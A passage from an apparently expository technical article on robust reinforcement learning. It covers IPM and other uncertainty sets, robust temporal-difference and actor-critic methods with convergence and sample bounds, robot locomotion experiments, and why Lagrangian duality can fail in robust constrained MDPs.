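$$\max_{W_1(q,p_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_qV=\min_{\eta\ge 0}\Big\{\eta\rho+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_0}\max_{x}\big[V(x)-\eta\,\|x-z\|_2\big]\Big\}.$$

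Here $\eta$ is a penalty per unit of probability times distance. In the example, with distance measured by the feature, the best $\eta$ is 2 at $\rho=0.1$ and the result is again 2.6. At $\rho=1.5$ the best $\eta$ is 0 and the result is 5, as it should be. But an algorithm has to find a new $\eta$ for every state and action, and search all states for the worst $x$ for each candidate $\eta$. The total variation formula requires the largest value over all states. The IPM formula requires only the nominal expectation and the norm of the weights, which an algorithm computes once per update, so it is practical for learning robust values from simulator samples.

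### The robust Bellman update

Putting the worst case into the robust Bellman operator gives

$$(T^\pi V)(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{p_0}V+\rho\,\|\bar w\|_2\big)\Big].$$

For rewards, the worst case is the lowest expectation, so the penalty has a minus sign. With an immediate cost of 0.4 and $\gamma=0.9$, the example gives $0.4+0.9\times 2.6=2.74$.

The penalty belongs inside the discount because it concerns the value of the next state. Zhou and colleagues place it there, but Ganguly and colleagues print their Equation 15 with the penalty outside, which would give $0.4+0.9\times 2.4+0.2=2.76$. This has the same effect as using a radius of $\rho/\gamma$, which is about 11% too large at $\gamma=0.9$ and 1% at $\gamma=0.99$. The policy becomes slightly more cautious than intended, which is usually harmless, but anyone comparing implementations should check which version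 each one uses.

Repeating the update has a simple outcome. The penalty raises the value of every state by the same amount, and a uniform increase changes only the intercept. Since $\bar w$ stays the same, the next update adds the same penalty again. Suppose that the policy's cost in the simulator is $V_0=\psi^\top w$. The worst-case cost is then $V_0+k$, where the constant satisfies $k=\gamma k+\gamma\rho\|\bar w\|_2$, so

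$$k=\frac{\gamma\rho\,\|\bar w\|_2}{1-\gamma}.$$

An engineer can therefore evaluate a policy robustly by evaluating it in the ordinary way and adding this constant, $k$. If the policy's simulated cost values are 1, 3 and 5, then at $\gamma=0.9$ and $\rho=0.1$, $k=1.8$, which is ten times the discounted penalty for a single step.

### How far the real cost can be from the simulated one

The same constant limits the gap between simulation and reality for any real model $P$ in the set. Let $V_P$ be the policy's cost from each state under $P$, and let $P_\pi$ and $P_{0,\pi}$ be the transition probabilities averaged over the policy's actions. Subtracting the two Bellman equations gives

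$$V_P-V_0=\gamma\,(P_\pi-P_{0,\pi})V_0+\gamma\,P_\pi(V_P-V_0).$$

The first term is at most $\gamma\rho\|\bar w\|_2$ in size, by the Cauchy–Schwarz step above. The second is at most $\gamma$ times the largest difference between $V_P$ and $V_0$. If $D$ is that largest difference, then $D\le\gamma\rho\|\bar w\|_2+\gamma D$, and so

$$|J(\pi,P)-J(\pi,P_0)|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\rho\,\|\bar w\|_2}{1-\gamma}.$$

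The proof uses only the weights of the simulated value function, so the real value function does not have to be linear in the features. With $\gamma=0.99$, the walking robot's safety constraint allows only about 0.001 of extra expected cost per step. If one unit of tilt adds 1 to the robot's future cost, the bound therefore guarantees safety only for radii up to about 0.001.

The older form of the simulation lemma bounds the same gap by $\gamma\delta H^2$. The IPM bound, $\gamma\rho H\|\bar w\|_2$, replaces one factor of $H$ with the norm of the weights, so it is much tighter when the cost depends only weakly on where the robot ends up. For example, suppose the only feature is 1 if the robot has fallen and 0 otherwise, and an upright robot never falls in the simulator. If a fallen robot stays down, the simulated cost is 0 from an upright state and 100 from a fallen one. The weight is then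 100, which equals $H$, and both bounds are 29.7 for $\rho=0.003$. If a fallen robot gets up with probability 0.1 on each step, the weight drops to 9.2 and the IPM bound to 2.7.

With a robot that stays down, the true worst case at $\rho=0.003$ is 22.9, so the formula is too high by about 30%. The excess comes from the fallen state, where the formula demands a probability above 1 of still being down on the next step. At larger radii this can even put policies in the wrong order. Compare a policy that never falls in the simulator with a reckless one that falls with probability 0.5 on every step, at $\rho=0.02$:

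| Policy | Simulated cost | Formula | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never falls | 0 | 198 | 66.4 |
| Falls with probability 0.5 per step | 98.0 | 101.9 | 98.1 |

The formula ranks the reckless policy higher. That policy will almost certainly fall soon, so starting upright adds little to its value, and with a weight of only 1.98 its penalty is small. The ranking reverses once $\rho$ exceeds $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is about 0.0101 here.

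No discounted cost can exceed $H$, so one remedy is to cap every state's value at 100 after each update. In this example, the cap restores both true worst cases. With many states, the capped values may no longer be linear in the features, and the algorithm then has to fit new weights, which introduces another error. A computed cost above $H$ indicates that the formula is being used outside the range where it is exact.

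### What the features leave out

A wrong model, like the one with the misplaced foot, can be at distance zero from the nominal model. Whether this matters depends on the value function, because the penalty protects only value functions that the features can represent. In the three-state example, the distribution (0.65, 0, 0.35) has the same mean feature as the nominal one, 0.7, so it belongs to the set even at radius zero. With values of 1, 3 and 5, the expected value is also the same under both distributions. But if the third state's value were 9, the expected value would be 3.2 under the nominal distribution and 3.8 under the other, while the distance between them would still be zero.

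This problem is dangerous for the stumbling robot from the comparison of sets. Its upright, stumbling and fallen states have tilts of 0, 1 and 3 and future costs of 1, 2 and 100. The simulator produces no falls, so a linear fit to simulated data gives $V=1+\text{tilt}$. This fits the simulated data perfectly but predicts a cost of 4 for the fallen state instead of 100. With $\rho=0.01$, the formula gives $1.01+0.01=1.02$, but the true worst expectation over the same set is 1.66. The formula is too low here because its derivation assumed that the value function is linear in the tilt, and the real one is not.

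Adding a feature for "fallen" solves this. The cost is then exactly $1+\text{tilt}+96\times\text{fallen}$, and the formula gives 1.97. The true worst-case expectation is 1.59, which is lower than before because the extra feature also makes the set smaller. The algorithm still has to learn the weight of 96, and it can't do so from runs in which the robot never falls, so the engineer would have to start some simulated runs with the robot on the ground.

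Small fitting errors also matter. If the linear function is within $\varepsilon$ of the true simulated cost in every state, each step can widen the gap by up to $2\varepsilon$ times the share of probability that the simulator misplaces. In the worst case that share is 1, and the bound on the gap becomes $\gamma H(\rho\|\bar w\|_2+2\varepsilon)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.01 then adds 1.98, which is more than the threshold of 1.1. This figure is pessimistic because it assumes that the fit is wrong in the most harmful way at every step. Still, the closed form doesn't guarantee safety unless someone has also checked the fit, especially in states that the simulator rarely visits.

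The features also determine the units of the radius. Multiplying a feature by 10 divides its weight by 10, so the same $\rho$ describes a smaller set and produces a smaller penalty. The engineer has to measure the radius with the same feature scaling as the value function.

Zhou and colleagues note that other norms work as well as the Euclidean one. One useful choice limits the sum of the absolute values of each test function's coefficients. The distance is then the largest shift in any single feature, and the penalty is $\rho\sum_i|\bar w_i|$. This fits measurements that come with a separate error interval for each feature. For the ten features and 200 transitions considered earlier, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of about ±0.245 for each feature, or a bound of about 0.77 on the length of the whole error vector. If the value function depends on only one feature, the penalty is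 0.245 times the absolute value of its weight with separate intervals, compared with 0.77 times under the Euclidean norm. The penalty with separate intervals is never larger than the Euclidean one, so it seems the better default when the data come in this form.

### The penalty as regularisation

In statistics, regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to a fitting problem, so that the fitted function doesn't react too strongly to small changes in the data. The IPM penalty looks similar but works differently. It does not shrink the weights of a given policy's value function, since it changes only the intercept. Its effect is on the choice between policies, because the worst-case cost of a policy is

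$$J(\pi,P_0)+\gamma\rho H\,\|\bar w^{\pi}\|_2 ,$$

and policies whose future cost depends strongly on the next state have larger weights.

For a single cost, the penalty may not change the optimal policy. Suppose the simulator's optimal value function is linear in the features and the formula is exact for every state and action. That function plus the constant $k$ then also solves the worst-case optimality equation, so the simulator's optimal policy is also optimal in the worst case. The uncertainty set allows an equally large shift after every action, so the penalty cancels when an algorithm compares two actions in the same state. To make the robot avoid actions whose outcomes the simulator predicts poorly, the engineer has to give those actions a larger radius.

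A safety constraint changes this because its threshold is fixed. In effect, the penalty tightens the threshold by an amount that depends on the policy. In an invented example, a fast gait has a simulated constraint cost of 1.00 and a weight of 1.5 on the tilt, while a careful gait has a cost of 1.05 and a weight of 0.3. With $\rho=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.99$, their worst-case costs are 1.15 and 1.08. At a threshold of 1.1, only the careful gait is feasible, although it stumbles more in the simulator. The objective cost has its own weights and therefore its own penalty.

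The penalty depends on the choice of distance. For each set, the table gives an upper bound on the increase over the nominal expectation and the value of that bound in the three-state example at $\rho=0.1$, where all four bounds are exact.

| Set | Largest possible addition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\rho\,(\max V-\min V)$ | 0.40 |
| Chi-squared | $\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_0}(V)}$ | 0.49 |
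| Wasserstein-1 | $\rho$ × steepest slope of $V$ | 0.20 |
| IPM on the features | $\rho\,\|\bar w\|_2$ | 0.20 |

A total variation set thus penalises the range of the value function, a chi-squared set penalises its spread over the simulated next states, and a Wasserstein set penalises its steepness. Some of these limits are not exact at every radius, and Huang and colleagues warn that variance-based expressions need additional conditions.

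The connection between robustness and regularisation was studied in statistical learning before reinforcement learning. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) names only a few earlier works on it in reinforcement learning, including Derman and Mannor (2020), which regularises an empirical value function through distributionally robust optimisation, and Husain and colleagues (2021). It then introduces a penalty that depends on both the policy and the value function, which aims to reduce the computation needed for robust learning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) instead penalises the gradient of the expected next value with respect to the simulator's parameters. This penalty is larger in states where a small change in a parameter such as friction would strongly affect the future cost, so it can distinguish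 between actions, unlike a uniform IPM penalty. The updates converge only if the transition probabilities are not too sensitive to the parameters.

Zhou and colleagues and Ganguly and colleagues both extend the IPM penalty to neural networks by adding the norm of all the network's parameters except the last layer's bias, but the derivation doesn't carry over to this case. In a network with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero, multiplying the weights and biases of one layer by 10 and dividing the weights of the next layer by 10 leaves the value function the same but changes the penalty. The penalty therefore cannot be the worst case over a fixed set of models. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the network version may not match any specific uncertainty set. In their locomotion simulations, with a radius of $10^{-5}$, the resulting policies sometimes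 did better than the ordinary ones even in the unmodified simulator, and they suspect that regularising the network helped its training. Such a benefit would not be evidence that the penalty protects against a worst case.

Treating the outputs of the last hidden layer as the features $\psi$ and penalising only the last layer's weights would match the theory more closely. The formula then holds for those features at any given moment. However, the features change during training, and this changes what the radius means, so the engineer would have to fix the features before measuring the gap to real transitions.

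## Learning worst-case values from simulator samples

The closed form for the IPM worst case contains the nominal expectation of the value function. A physics simulator returns only one sampled next state at a time, not this expectation. Temporal-difference learning is the standard way to estimate a policy's cost from such samples. It corrects each prediction using the cost that follows it and the prediction for the next state. Zhou and colleagues adapted the linear-feature version to worst-case costs by adding the IPM penalty to every correction.

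### One update, line by line

The algorithm stores one weight vector $w$, predicts $V_w(s)=\psi(s)^\top w$, and repeats four steps:

1. In the current state $s$, draw an action $a$ from the policy.
2. Run the simulator for one step and record the cost $c(s,a)$ and the next state $s'$.
3. Compute the target $y=c(s,a)+\gamma\big(V_w(s')+\rho\,\|\bar w\|_2\big)$.
4. Replace $w$ with $w+\alpha\,\big(y-V_w(s)\big)\,\psi(s)$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size, and continue from $s'$.

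With $\rho=0$ this is ordinary temporal-difference learning.

In the three-state example, the features are $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$, and the weights $w=(1,2)$ give values of 1, 3 and 5. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, $\rho=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.1$. The robot is in the second state and incurs a cost of 0.4, and the simulator moves it to the third state. The target is $0.4+0.9\times(5+0.1\times 2)=5.08$. The prediction was 3, so the error is 2.08, and the new weights are $(1,2)+0.1\times 2.08\times(1,1)=(1.208,\,2.208)$. Without the penalty $0.1\times 2$, the target would have been 4.90 and the new weights $(1.19,\,2.19)$.

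If the simulator had moved the robot to the first or second state, the target would have been 1.48 or 3.28, respectively. Weighted by the nominal probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three possible targets average 2.74, which equals the robust Bellman update computed earlier. The worst-case expectation differs from the nominal one by a number that depends only on the current weights. A target built from a single simulated next state is therefore correct on average, and the algorithm never has to sample from the worst model.

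KL balls don't have this property. Their formula takes the logarithm of an expectation. If a single sampled next state replaces that expectation, the minimum over the temperature is $V(s')$, and averaging such estimates gives the nominal expectation, with no robustness. A correct estimate needs many samples for the same state and action, or additional learned functions.

### When the iteration converges

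Zhou and colleagues prove convergence under several conditions. The features must be linearly independent, the step sizes must shrink in proportion to $1/k$ at step $k$, and the states that the policy visits in the simulator must approach a unique long-run distribution at a geometric rate. The radius must also satisfy

$$\rho<\kappa\,\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma},$$

where $\kappa$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\psi(s)\psi(s)^\top$ over the visited states.

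The limit on the radius comes from the linear approximation. A robust Bellman update usually produces a function that is not linear in the features, and the algorithm in effect replaces it with the closest linear function, where frequently visited states count more. This projection can increase the largest error, so the usual proof that each update shrinks the largest error by a factor $\gamma$ no longer works. Neither the projection nor averaging over the simulator's next states increases the mean squared error over the visited states. The penalty can increase it, because two value estimates with different weights have different penalties. Limiting the radius keeps this difference small enough that each update still shrinks the mean squared error.

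If the policy visits the three states equally often, $\kappa$ is about 0.28. The limit is then 0.031 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.0028 at $\gamma=0.99$, so our radius of 0.1 is outside the proven range. But the condition is stricter than necessary. If every feature except the constant averages zero over the visited states, the penalty has no effect on average on the weights in $\bar w$, because it adds the same number to every target. These weights then follow ordinary temporal-difference learning, which converges for linear features, and the intercept settles after them at any radius. Subtracting each feature's average is therefore an easy precaution. It also makes the code easier to test, because a robust run and an ordinary run should end with the same $\bar w$ and with intercepts that differ by $\gamma\rho H\|\bar w\|_2$.

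Under the stated conditions, the mean squared error of the weights after $K$ steps is of order $1/K$, up to logarithmic factors. Reducing the root-mean-square error tenfold therefore takes about 100 times as many steps. More steps don't remove the error that arises when the features can't represent the robust value, and the bound on that error grows without limit as the radius approaches the edge of the permitted range.

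### Double sampling

The IPM penalty is unsuitable when the value function is not linear in fixed features, or when some actions are riskier than others and the engineer cannot measure a separate radius for each. For these cases, Zhou and colleagues propose double sampling. The simulator draws several next states for the same state and action, and an imagined opponent shifts the weights among them towards the costlier ones. With two draws, the target in cost form is

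$$y=c(s,a)+\gamma\Big[\tfrac12\big(V(s_1')+V(s_2')\big)+\rho\,\big|V(s_1')-V(s_2')\big|\Big].$$

The state with the higher cost gets a weight of $\tfrac12+\rho$ and the other gets $\tfrac12-\rho$. The run then continues from one of the two, chosen with equal probability, so the visited states still follow the simulator's dynamics. The uncertainty set is defined implicitly as the next-state distributions that such an opponent can produce, and the target is an unbiased estimate of the worst case over this set.

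Suppose the robot stumbles with a nominal probability of 0.010 and $\rho=1/6$. Both draws are stumbles with probability 0.0001, and exactly one is a stumble with probability 0.0198. When exactly one is a stumble, the opponent gives the stumble a weight of 2/3, so the worst-case probability of stumbling is $0.0001+0.0198\times\tfrac23=0.0133$. This is just enough to cover the real probability of 0.013 on the slippery floor from the opening example.

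Double sampling penalises the spread of the simulated outcomes, so it penalises an action with unpredictable consequences more than a safe one. Like a KL ball, however, it gives no protection when the simulator is deterministic, because both samples are then the same state and the penalty is zero. It also requires a simulator that can be reset to the same state, as the widely used physics engine MuJoCo can.

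The convergence proof for double sampling relies on a condition that Aviv Tamar and coauthors introduced in 2014, often called transition dominance. It requires some $\beta<1$ such that $\gamma q(s')\le\beta p_0(s')$ for every next state and every model in the set. At $\gamma=0.99$, this means no model can raise the probability of any next state by more than about 1%. With two draws, a radius below $(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$, or 0.005, satisfies the condition, but the worst-case probability of a stumble then rises only from 0.0100 to 0.0101. Zhou and colleagues used $\rho=1/6$ and $\gamma=0.99$ in their locomotion experiments, a radius 33 times the proven limit. They also show that with KL, total variation and chi-squared sets, for any positive radius, some well-mixing simulator violates the condition.

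### From a robust value to a better policy

Zhou and colleagues combine this estimator with a policy update in a method they call the robust natural actor-critic. The critic estimates the value function of the current policy, and the actor changes the policy. The two alternate for $T$ rounds, using $K$ simulator steps per round for the critic and $N$ for the actor. Ganguly and colleagues later built their constrained actor-critic on the same IPM set.

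The actor has to compare actions, so it needs the robust Q-function, the worst-case cost of taking action $a$ now and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{q\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\mathbb{E}_qV.$$

To estimate the robust Q-function, the actor keeps the critic's weights fixed, computes the penalised target $y$ for each visited state and action, and fits a linear function of state-action features to these targets by regression. The regression approximates the robust Q-function because $y$ has the right average for each state and action. Averaging the costs of simulated runs would give the nominal Q-function instead. Ma and colleagues also obtain their Q-function from a robust value function, which can be learned with this temporal-difference method, among other methods.

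The policy update is a natural policy gradient step, which limits the change in the action probabilities rather than in the parameters. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in the features, up to normalisation, it has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi(a|s)\,e^{-\eta\,\hat Q(s,a)},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\hat Q$ the fitted Q-function. If two actions are equally likely and have robust costs of 2.74 and 2.24, a step with $\eta=1$ raises the probability of the cheaper one to 0.62.

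With a uniform IPM radius, the penalty cancels in this comparison, as it did for the optimal policy. The robust method therefore produces the same sequence of policies as the ordinary one, provided the fits are exact and the action features can represent a constant. In that case, the robust critic is useful only when there is a safety threshold.

Errors in the critic affect the policy through $\hat Q$. Translated to costs, the improvement theorem of Zhou and colleagues bounds the worst-case cost after an update by

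$$J(\pi_{t+1})\le J(\pi_t)-\frac{D_t}{(1-\gamma)\,\eta_t}+H\varepsilon_t ,$$

where $D_t\ge 0$ is the sum of the two KL divergences between the old and the new policy, averaged over visited states. The term $\varepsilon_t$ measures how much the errors in $\hat Q$ distort the comparison between actions. An error that is equal for all actions in a state cancels out. What remains is multiplied by the effective horizon, so with $H=100$, an $\varepsilon_t$ of 0.001 could raise the cost by 0.1, which is the walking robot's whole safety margin.

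The sampling part of $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K+1/\sqrt N$, up to logarithms. But the theorem averages the error over the states that the new policy visits under its worst model, while the training data come from the simulator. To account for this difference, the proof relies on a conversion factor being finite. If the worst model leads to fallen states that never occur in the simulator, and a separate feature describes them, the factor is infinite and the bound gives no information.

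### How many samples the method needs

When the policy step size grows geometrically, the distance to the optimal robust value shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, until only sampling and approximation error remains. Each round takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples for an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, and the number of rounds grows only logarithmically in $1/\varepsilon$, so the total is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. A constant step size takes about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds and therefore about $1/\varepsilon^3$ samples. Zhou and colleagues still prefer a constant step size in practice, because growing steps introduce large constant factors and do not extend well to more general policies. For a general class of differentiable policies, the total is of order $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples.

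Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, point out that the result for a constant step size also assumes transition dominance. An IPM set generally violates this assumption if it allows a next state that has zero probability in the simulator. The guarantee therefore does not cover deterministic simulators, where the IPM set is most attractive.

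### Experiments in MuJoCo and on a TurtleBot

For the experiments, Zhou and colleagues replaced the linear functions with neural networks and the actor's update with a robust version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in each step. They trained for 3 million steps on three simulated MuJoCo robots and then changed the physics. They raised the stiffness of the one-legged Hopper's leg joint from 0 to as much as 50 and that of Walker's foot joints to as much as 40, and they reduced the range of HalfCheetah's back actuators from 1.0 to as little as 0.3. The reported curves are averages over 30 training runs.

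In these tests, the robust policies lost reward more slowly than ordinary PPO as the changes grew. Double sampling did slightly worse than PPO in the unmodified simulator. Double sampling needs a random simulator, so the experimenters added uniform noise of up to 0.005 to the actions, whereas the IPM version trained on the original deterministic simulator.

Comparisons with other algorithms were less one-sided. Soft actor-critic, a standard method that rewards randomness in the policy, performed about as well as the robust version when Hopper's gravity changed and worse when its joint stiffened. On HalfCheetah it scored more than 14,000, while all the PPO-based methods scored less than 3,000. Zhou and colleagues left soft actor-critic out of that comparison. It took at least five times as long to train, but an engineer who cares about absolute performance on HalfCheetah might still prefer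 it.

The TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, had to reach a target within 2 metres while driving at a fixed 15 cm/s. The policy controlled only the turning rate, through an action between −2 and 2. At test time, noise between 1.0 and 1.5 pushed every action in the same direction, equivalent to an unwanted turn of 0.75 to 1.1 radians per second. The table shows how often each method reached the target.

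| Training simulator | Robust method | Random action noise | Dynamics randomisation | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, double sampling | 100% | 67.5% | 9% | 0% |
| Deterministic, IPM | 100% | 13% | 2% | 0% |

These rates appear to come from the Gazebo simulator, like the trajectories published with them. The evidence from the physical robot is a video. The differences are large, but the worst-case guarantee does not explain them. In the double-sampling case, the training noise lay between −0.5 and 0.5, so the same command generally led to different next states in training and in the test. Reweighting simulated next states cannot produce the test dynamics, whatever the radius of the uncertainty set. The experiments therefore show that the policies generalised beyond their uncertainty set in this task. The experiments included no separate safety constraint.

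### Penalising the last layer of a network

A neural critic can be written as $V(s)=h(s)^\top v+v_0$, where $h(s)$ is the output of the last hidden layer. Penalising only the last layer means adding $\rho\|v\|_2$, which the IPM derivation justifies as long as $h$ stays fixed. The bias $v_0$ is the intercept, so the penalty excludes it.

Once training changes $h$, the method is heuristic, because the convergence proof for linear features no longer applies and the true robust value may not be linear in the current features. For general value functions, Zhou and colleagues prove results only for double sampling.

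Their implementation also penalises the earlier layers, which makes the results harder to interpret. In the algorithm as printed, the norm is computed from the previous critic's parameters, so the penalty is a single constant for the whole batch. It is the same for all actions and does not pull the new weights towards zero, as regularisation normally would. It is therefore unclear why the IPM policies were more robust in MuJoCo.

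Training can also weaken a last-layer penalty by rescaling the features, because the radius depends on their scale. If the features grow tenfold while $v$ shrinks from $(3,4)$ to $(0.3,0.4)$, the critic computes the same values, but at $\rho=0.01$ the penalty falls from 0.05 to 0.005, as if the radius had dropped to 0.001. An optimiser that differentiates the penalty can reduce it this way without making the policy any safer.

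One solution is to measure shifts in standard deviations. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of $h$ over the visited states, and use the penalty

$$\rho\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}.$$

The square root is the standard deviation of $V$ over those states, so no linear rescaling of the last layer affects it. If three equally visited states have values 1, 3 and 5, it is 1.63, and $\rho=0.1$ adds 0.163 before discounting. With centred features in these units, $\kappa$ is 1, and the convergence condition becomes $\rho<(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, or about 0.01 at $\gamma=0.99$. Measuring the radius in these units requires care when a feature such as "fallen" hardly varies in the simulator, because even a few real falls can then shift it by many standard deviations.

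### Finite-sample results for other sets

Wang and Zou, in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, had already developed robust Q-learning from a single simulated run. Q-learning estimates the Q-function of the best policy without a separate actor. For contamination sets, the target in cost form is $c+\gamma\big[(1-\rho)V(s')+\rho\max_xV(x)\big]$. This target is also unbiased when computed from one sampled next state, but computing the maximum over all states makes it impractical for large problems. Their method with linear features evaluates a given policy and is guaranteed to converge to a stationary point of the approximation error, which need not be the best fit.

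The difficulty with chi-squared sets is a square root. In cost form, the worst case is

$$\max_{\chi^2(q\|p_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_qV=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\sqrt{1+\rho}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[(V-\eta)_+^2\big]}\Big\},$$

where $\eta$ is now a cost level and $(x)_+$ stands for $\max(x,0)$. One next state gives an unbiased estimate of the expectation but not of its root. Mandal and colleagues remove the root with the identity $\sqrt z=\min_{u>0}\tfrac12(z/u+u)$. For fixed $\eta$ and $u$, the expression is linear in the expectation, so one sample is enough. The algorithm learns $\eta$ and $u$ as functions of the state and action, and keeps $u$ above a small positive floor, at the price of a small bias.

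It also keeps the value function in the target fixed for a block of steps before updating it. The proof can then use the contraction of the exact robust operator and needs no limit on the radius or the discount factor. It does assume fast mixing, well-conditioned features, and function classes that can represent each robust update closely enough. Even under these assumptions, the number of samples shown to be sufficient is of order $1/\varepsilon^6$, so ten times the accuracy could require a million times as much data. The resulting policy's loss can also be up to $2H$ times the error in the Q-function, so at $\gamma=0.99$ an error of 0.001 permits a loss of 0.2.

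Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, treat long-run averages without discounting. They assume a finite number of states and actions, and radii small enough that every policy forgets its starting state under every model in the set. The sample counts for the three approaches, up to logarithmic factors, are:

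| Source | Sets | Setting | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | IPM, double sampling | Linear features, discounted | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ (growing steps) or $\varepsilon^{-3}$ (constant step) |
| Mandal and colleagues | Chi-squared | Linear features, discounted, one continuous run | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ |
| Xu and colleagues | Contamination | Finite, average reward, actor-critic | $SA\,\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
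| Xu and colleagues | Total variation, Wasserstein | Finite, average reward, actor-critic | $(SA)^2\,\varepsilon^{-2}$ |

Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, $(SA)^2$ is 100 million. The rates are upper bounds under different assumptions, and $\varepsilon$ measures different errors, so the table does not show that chi-squared sets are inherently harder to learn.

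Huang and colleagues extend finite-sample bounds to continuous states and actions for Wasserstein, total variation, KL and chi-squared sets. They first fit a diffusion model, a generative neural network, to independent recorded transitions, then use it as the nominal model. In each round, they collect new data under the current policy to estimate its robust Q-function. The bounds assume that the data cover the relevant states and actions and that the unknown functions are regular enough. The bounds separate the critic's error from the fitted model's error, which more critic data cannot reduce. The chosen radius is not guaranteed to cover the model's error. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a related robust version of soft actor-critic for recorded data, continuous actions and KL sets.

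Learning online is harder because the algorithm has neither a resettable simulator nor recorded data and must explore while it learns. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) study fixed-length tasks with uncertainty sets such as KL and chi-squared balls. They bound the regret, the total gap between the optimal robust value and the robust values of the policies used. The regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average gap tends to zero. The bound depends on the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, a measure of how many separate trials it takes to expose errors in the candidate value functions, and not on the number of states or actions.

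The result requires that every next state possible under a model in the set is also possible in the training environment. KL and chi-squared sets satisfy this requirement automatically, but total variation sets need an extra assumption. Without it, the number of samples can grow exponentially, since the algorithm may have to learn about a critical state that it almost never reaches. For the walking robot, the assumption rules out the fall that the simulator leaves out.

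## When a Lagrange multiplier fails to enforce the constraint

With worst-case estimates of both costs, an engineer can check whether a given policy is feasible. Training also needs a rule for trading one cost against the other. The usual rule is a Lagrange multiplier $y\ge 0$, which acts as a price on each unit of violation. If $J_i(\pi)$ stands for the worst-case cost $\max_{P\in\mathcal P}J_i(\pi,P)$, the Lagrangian is

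$$L(\pi,y)=J_0(\pi)+y\,\big(J_1(\pi)-b\big).$$

### Primal-dual training

A primal-dual method alternates between two updates. It changes the policy to lower $L$ at the current price, and then adjusts the price according to the remaining violation:

$$y\leftarrow\max\{0,\;y+\eta\,(J_1(\pi)-b)\}.$$

Suppose the walking robot's worst-case constraint cost is 1.3, the threshold is 1.1 and the multiplier $y$ is 2. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.5, the multiplier rises to 2.1, so the next policy update penalizes stumbling slightly more. Once the worst-case cost is below 1.1, the multiplier falls again, which keeps the robot from walking more carefully than necessary. Nobody has to choose the multiplier in advance. In an ordinary constrained MDP, each policy update is also a standard reinforcement learning problem with the cost $c_0+y\,c_1$.

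Whether this leads to the right policy depends on the order of two optimisations. For a fixed policy, maximising $L$ over nonnegative multipliers gives $J_0$ if the policy is feasible and infinity if it is not. Minimising this maximum over all policies is therefore the original constrained problem, and the minimum is the primal value. A primal-dual method in effect reverses this order. It minimises $L$ over policies for each multiplier, then finds the multiplier that makes this minimum highest, which gives the dual value. The dual value can't exceed the primal value, because for any nonnegative multiplier the Lagrangian of the best feasible policy is at most its $J_0$. Strong duality means that the two values are equal, and any difference between them is a duality gap.

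### Why it works with a single model

With a single model $P$, strong duality follows from a change of variables. The occupancy measure $d(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Both costs are linear in it, since $J_i=\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,c_i(s,a)$. A nonnegative function $d$ is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when every state $s'$ satisfies

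$$\sum_a d(s',a)=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,d(s,a).$$

The discounted visits to a state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. Dividing $d(s,a)$ by its sum over actions recovers the policy. The conditions on $d$ are all linear, so the set of occupancy measures is convex. The constrained problem becomes a linear program, which has no duality gap if it has a feasible solution and a finite optimum.

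Most analyses also assume Slater's condition, which requires a policy that meets the constraint with some slack $\zeta>0$. This keeps the optimal multiplier finite. For any multiplier $y$, the Lagrangian of such a policy is at most $H-y\zeta$. The dual value at $y=0$ is at least 0, so the optimal multiplier cannot exceed $H/\zeta$. With $H=100$ and $\zeta=0.1$, this bound is 1,000.

### Where the argument breaks

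*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) explains why this proof does not carry over to an uncertainty set. With one model, the Lagrangian is the discounted total of a single cost function, $c_0+y(c_1-b/H)$. With several models, $J_0$ may come from the heavy-load model and $J_1$ from the slippery-floor model, in which case no single occupancy measure describes both.

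Averaging fails for the same reason. Under the heavy load, some policy has the average occupancy measure of two given gaits. The same is true on the slippery floor, but the policy may be a different one.

The failure of one proof doesn't show that strong duality is false, but Ma and colleagues disproved it with a two-state counterexample. The example is easiest to follow in rewards, which is how they stated it. In state $s_0$ the controller either stays or tries to leave. An attempt to leave fails with probability $p$, which lies between 0.25 and 0.75. If it succeeds, the controller spends one step in state $s_1$ and returns. Each step in $s_0$ earns an objective reward of 1, and each step in $s_1$ earns a constraint reward of 1. The task is to maximise the worst-case objective reward $V_0$ while keeping the worst-case constraint reward $V_1$ at or above a threshold $d$, starting from $s_0$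 with $\gamma=0.5$.

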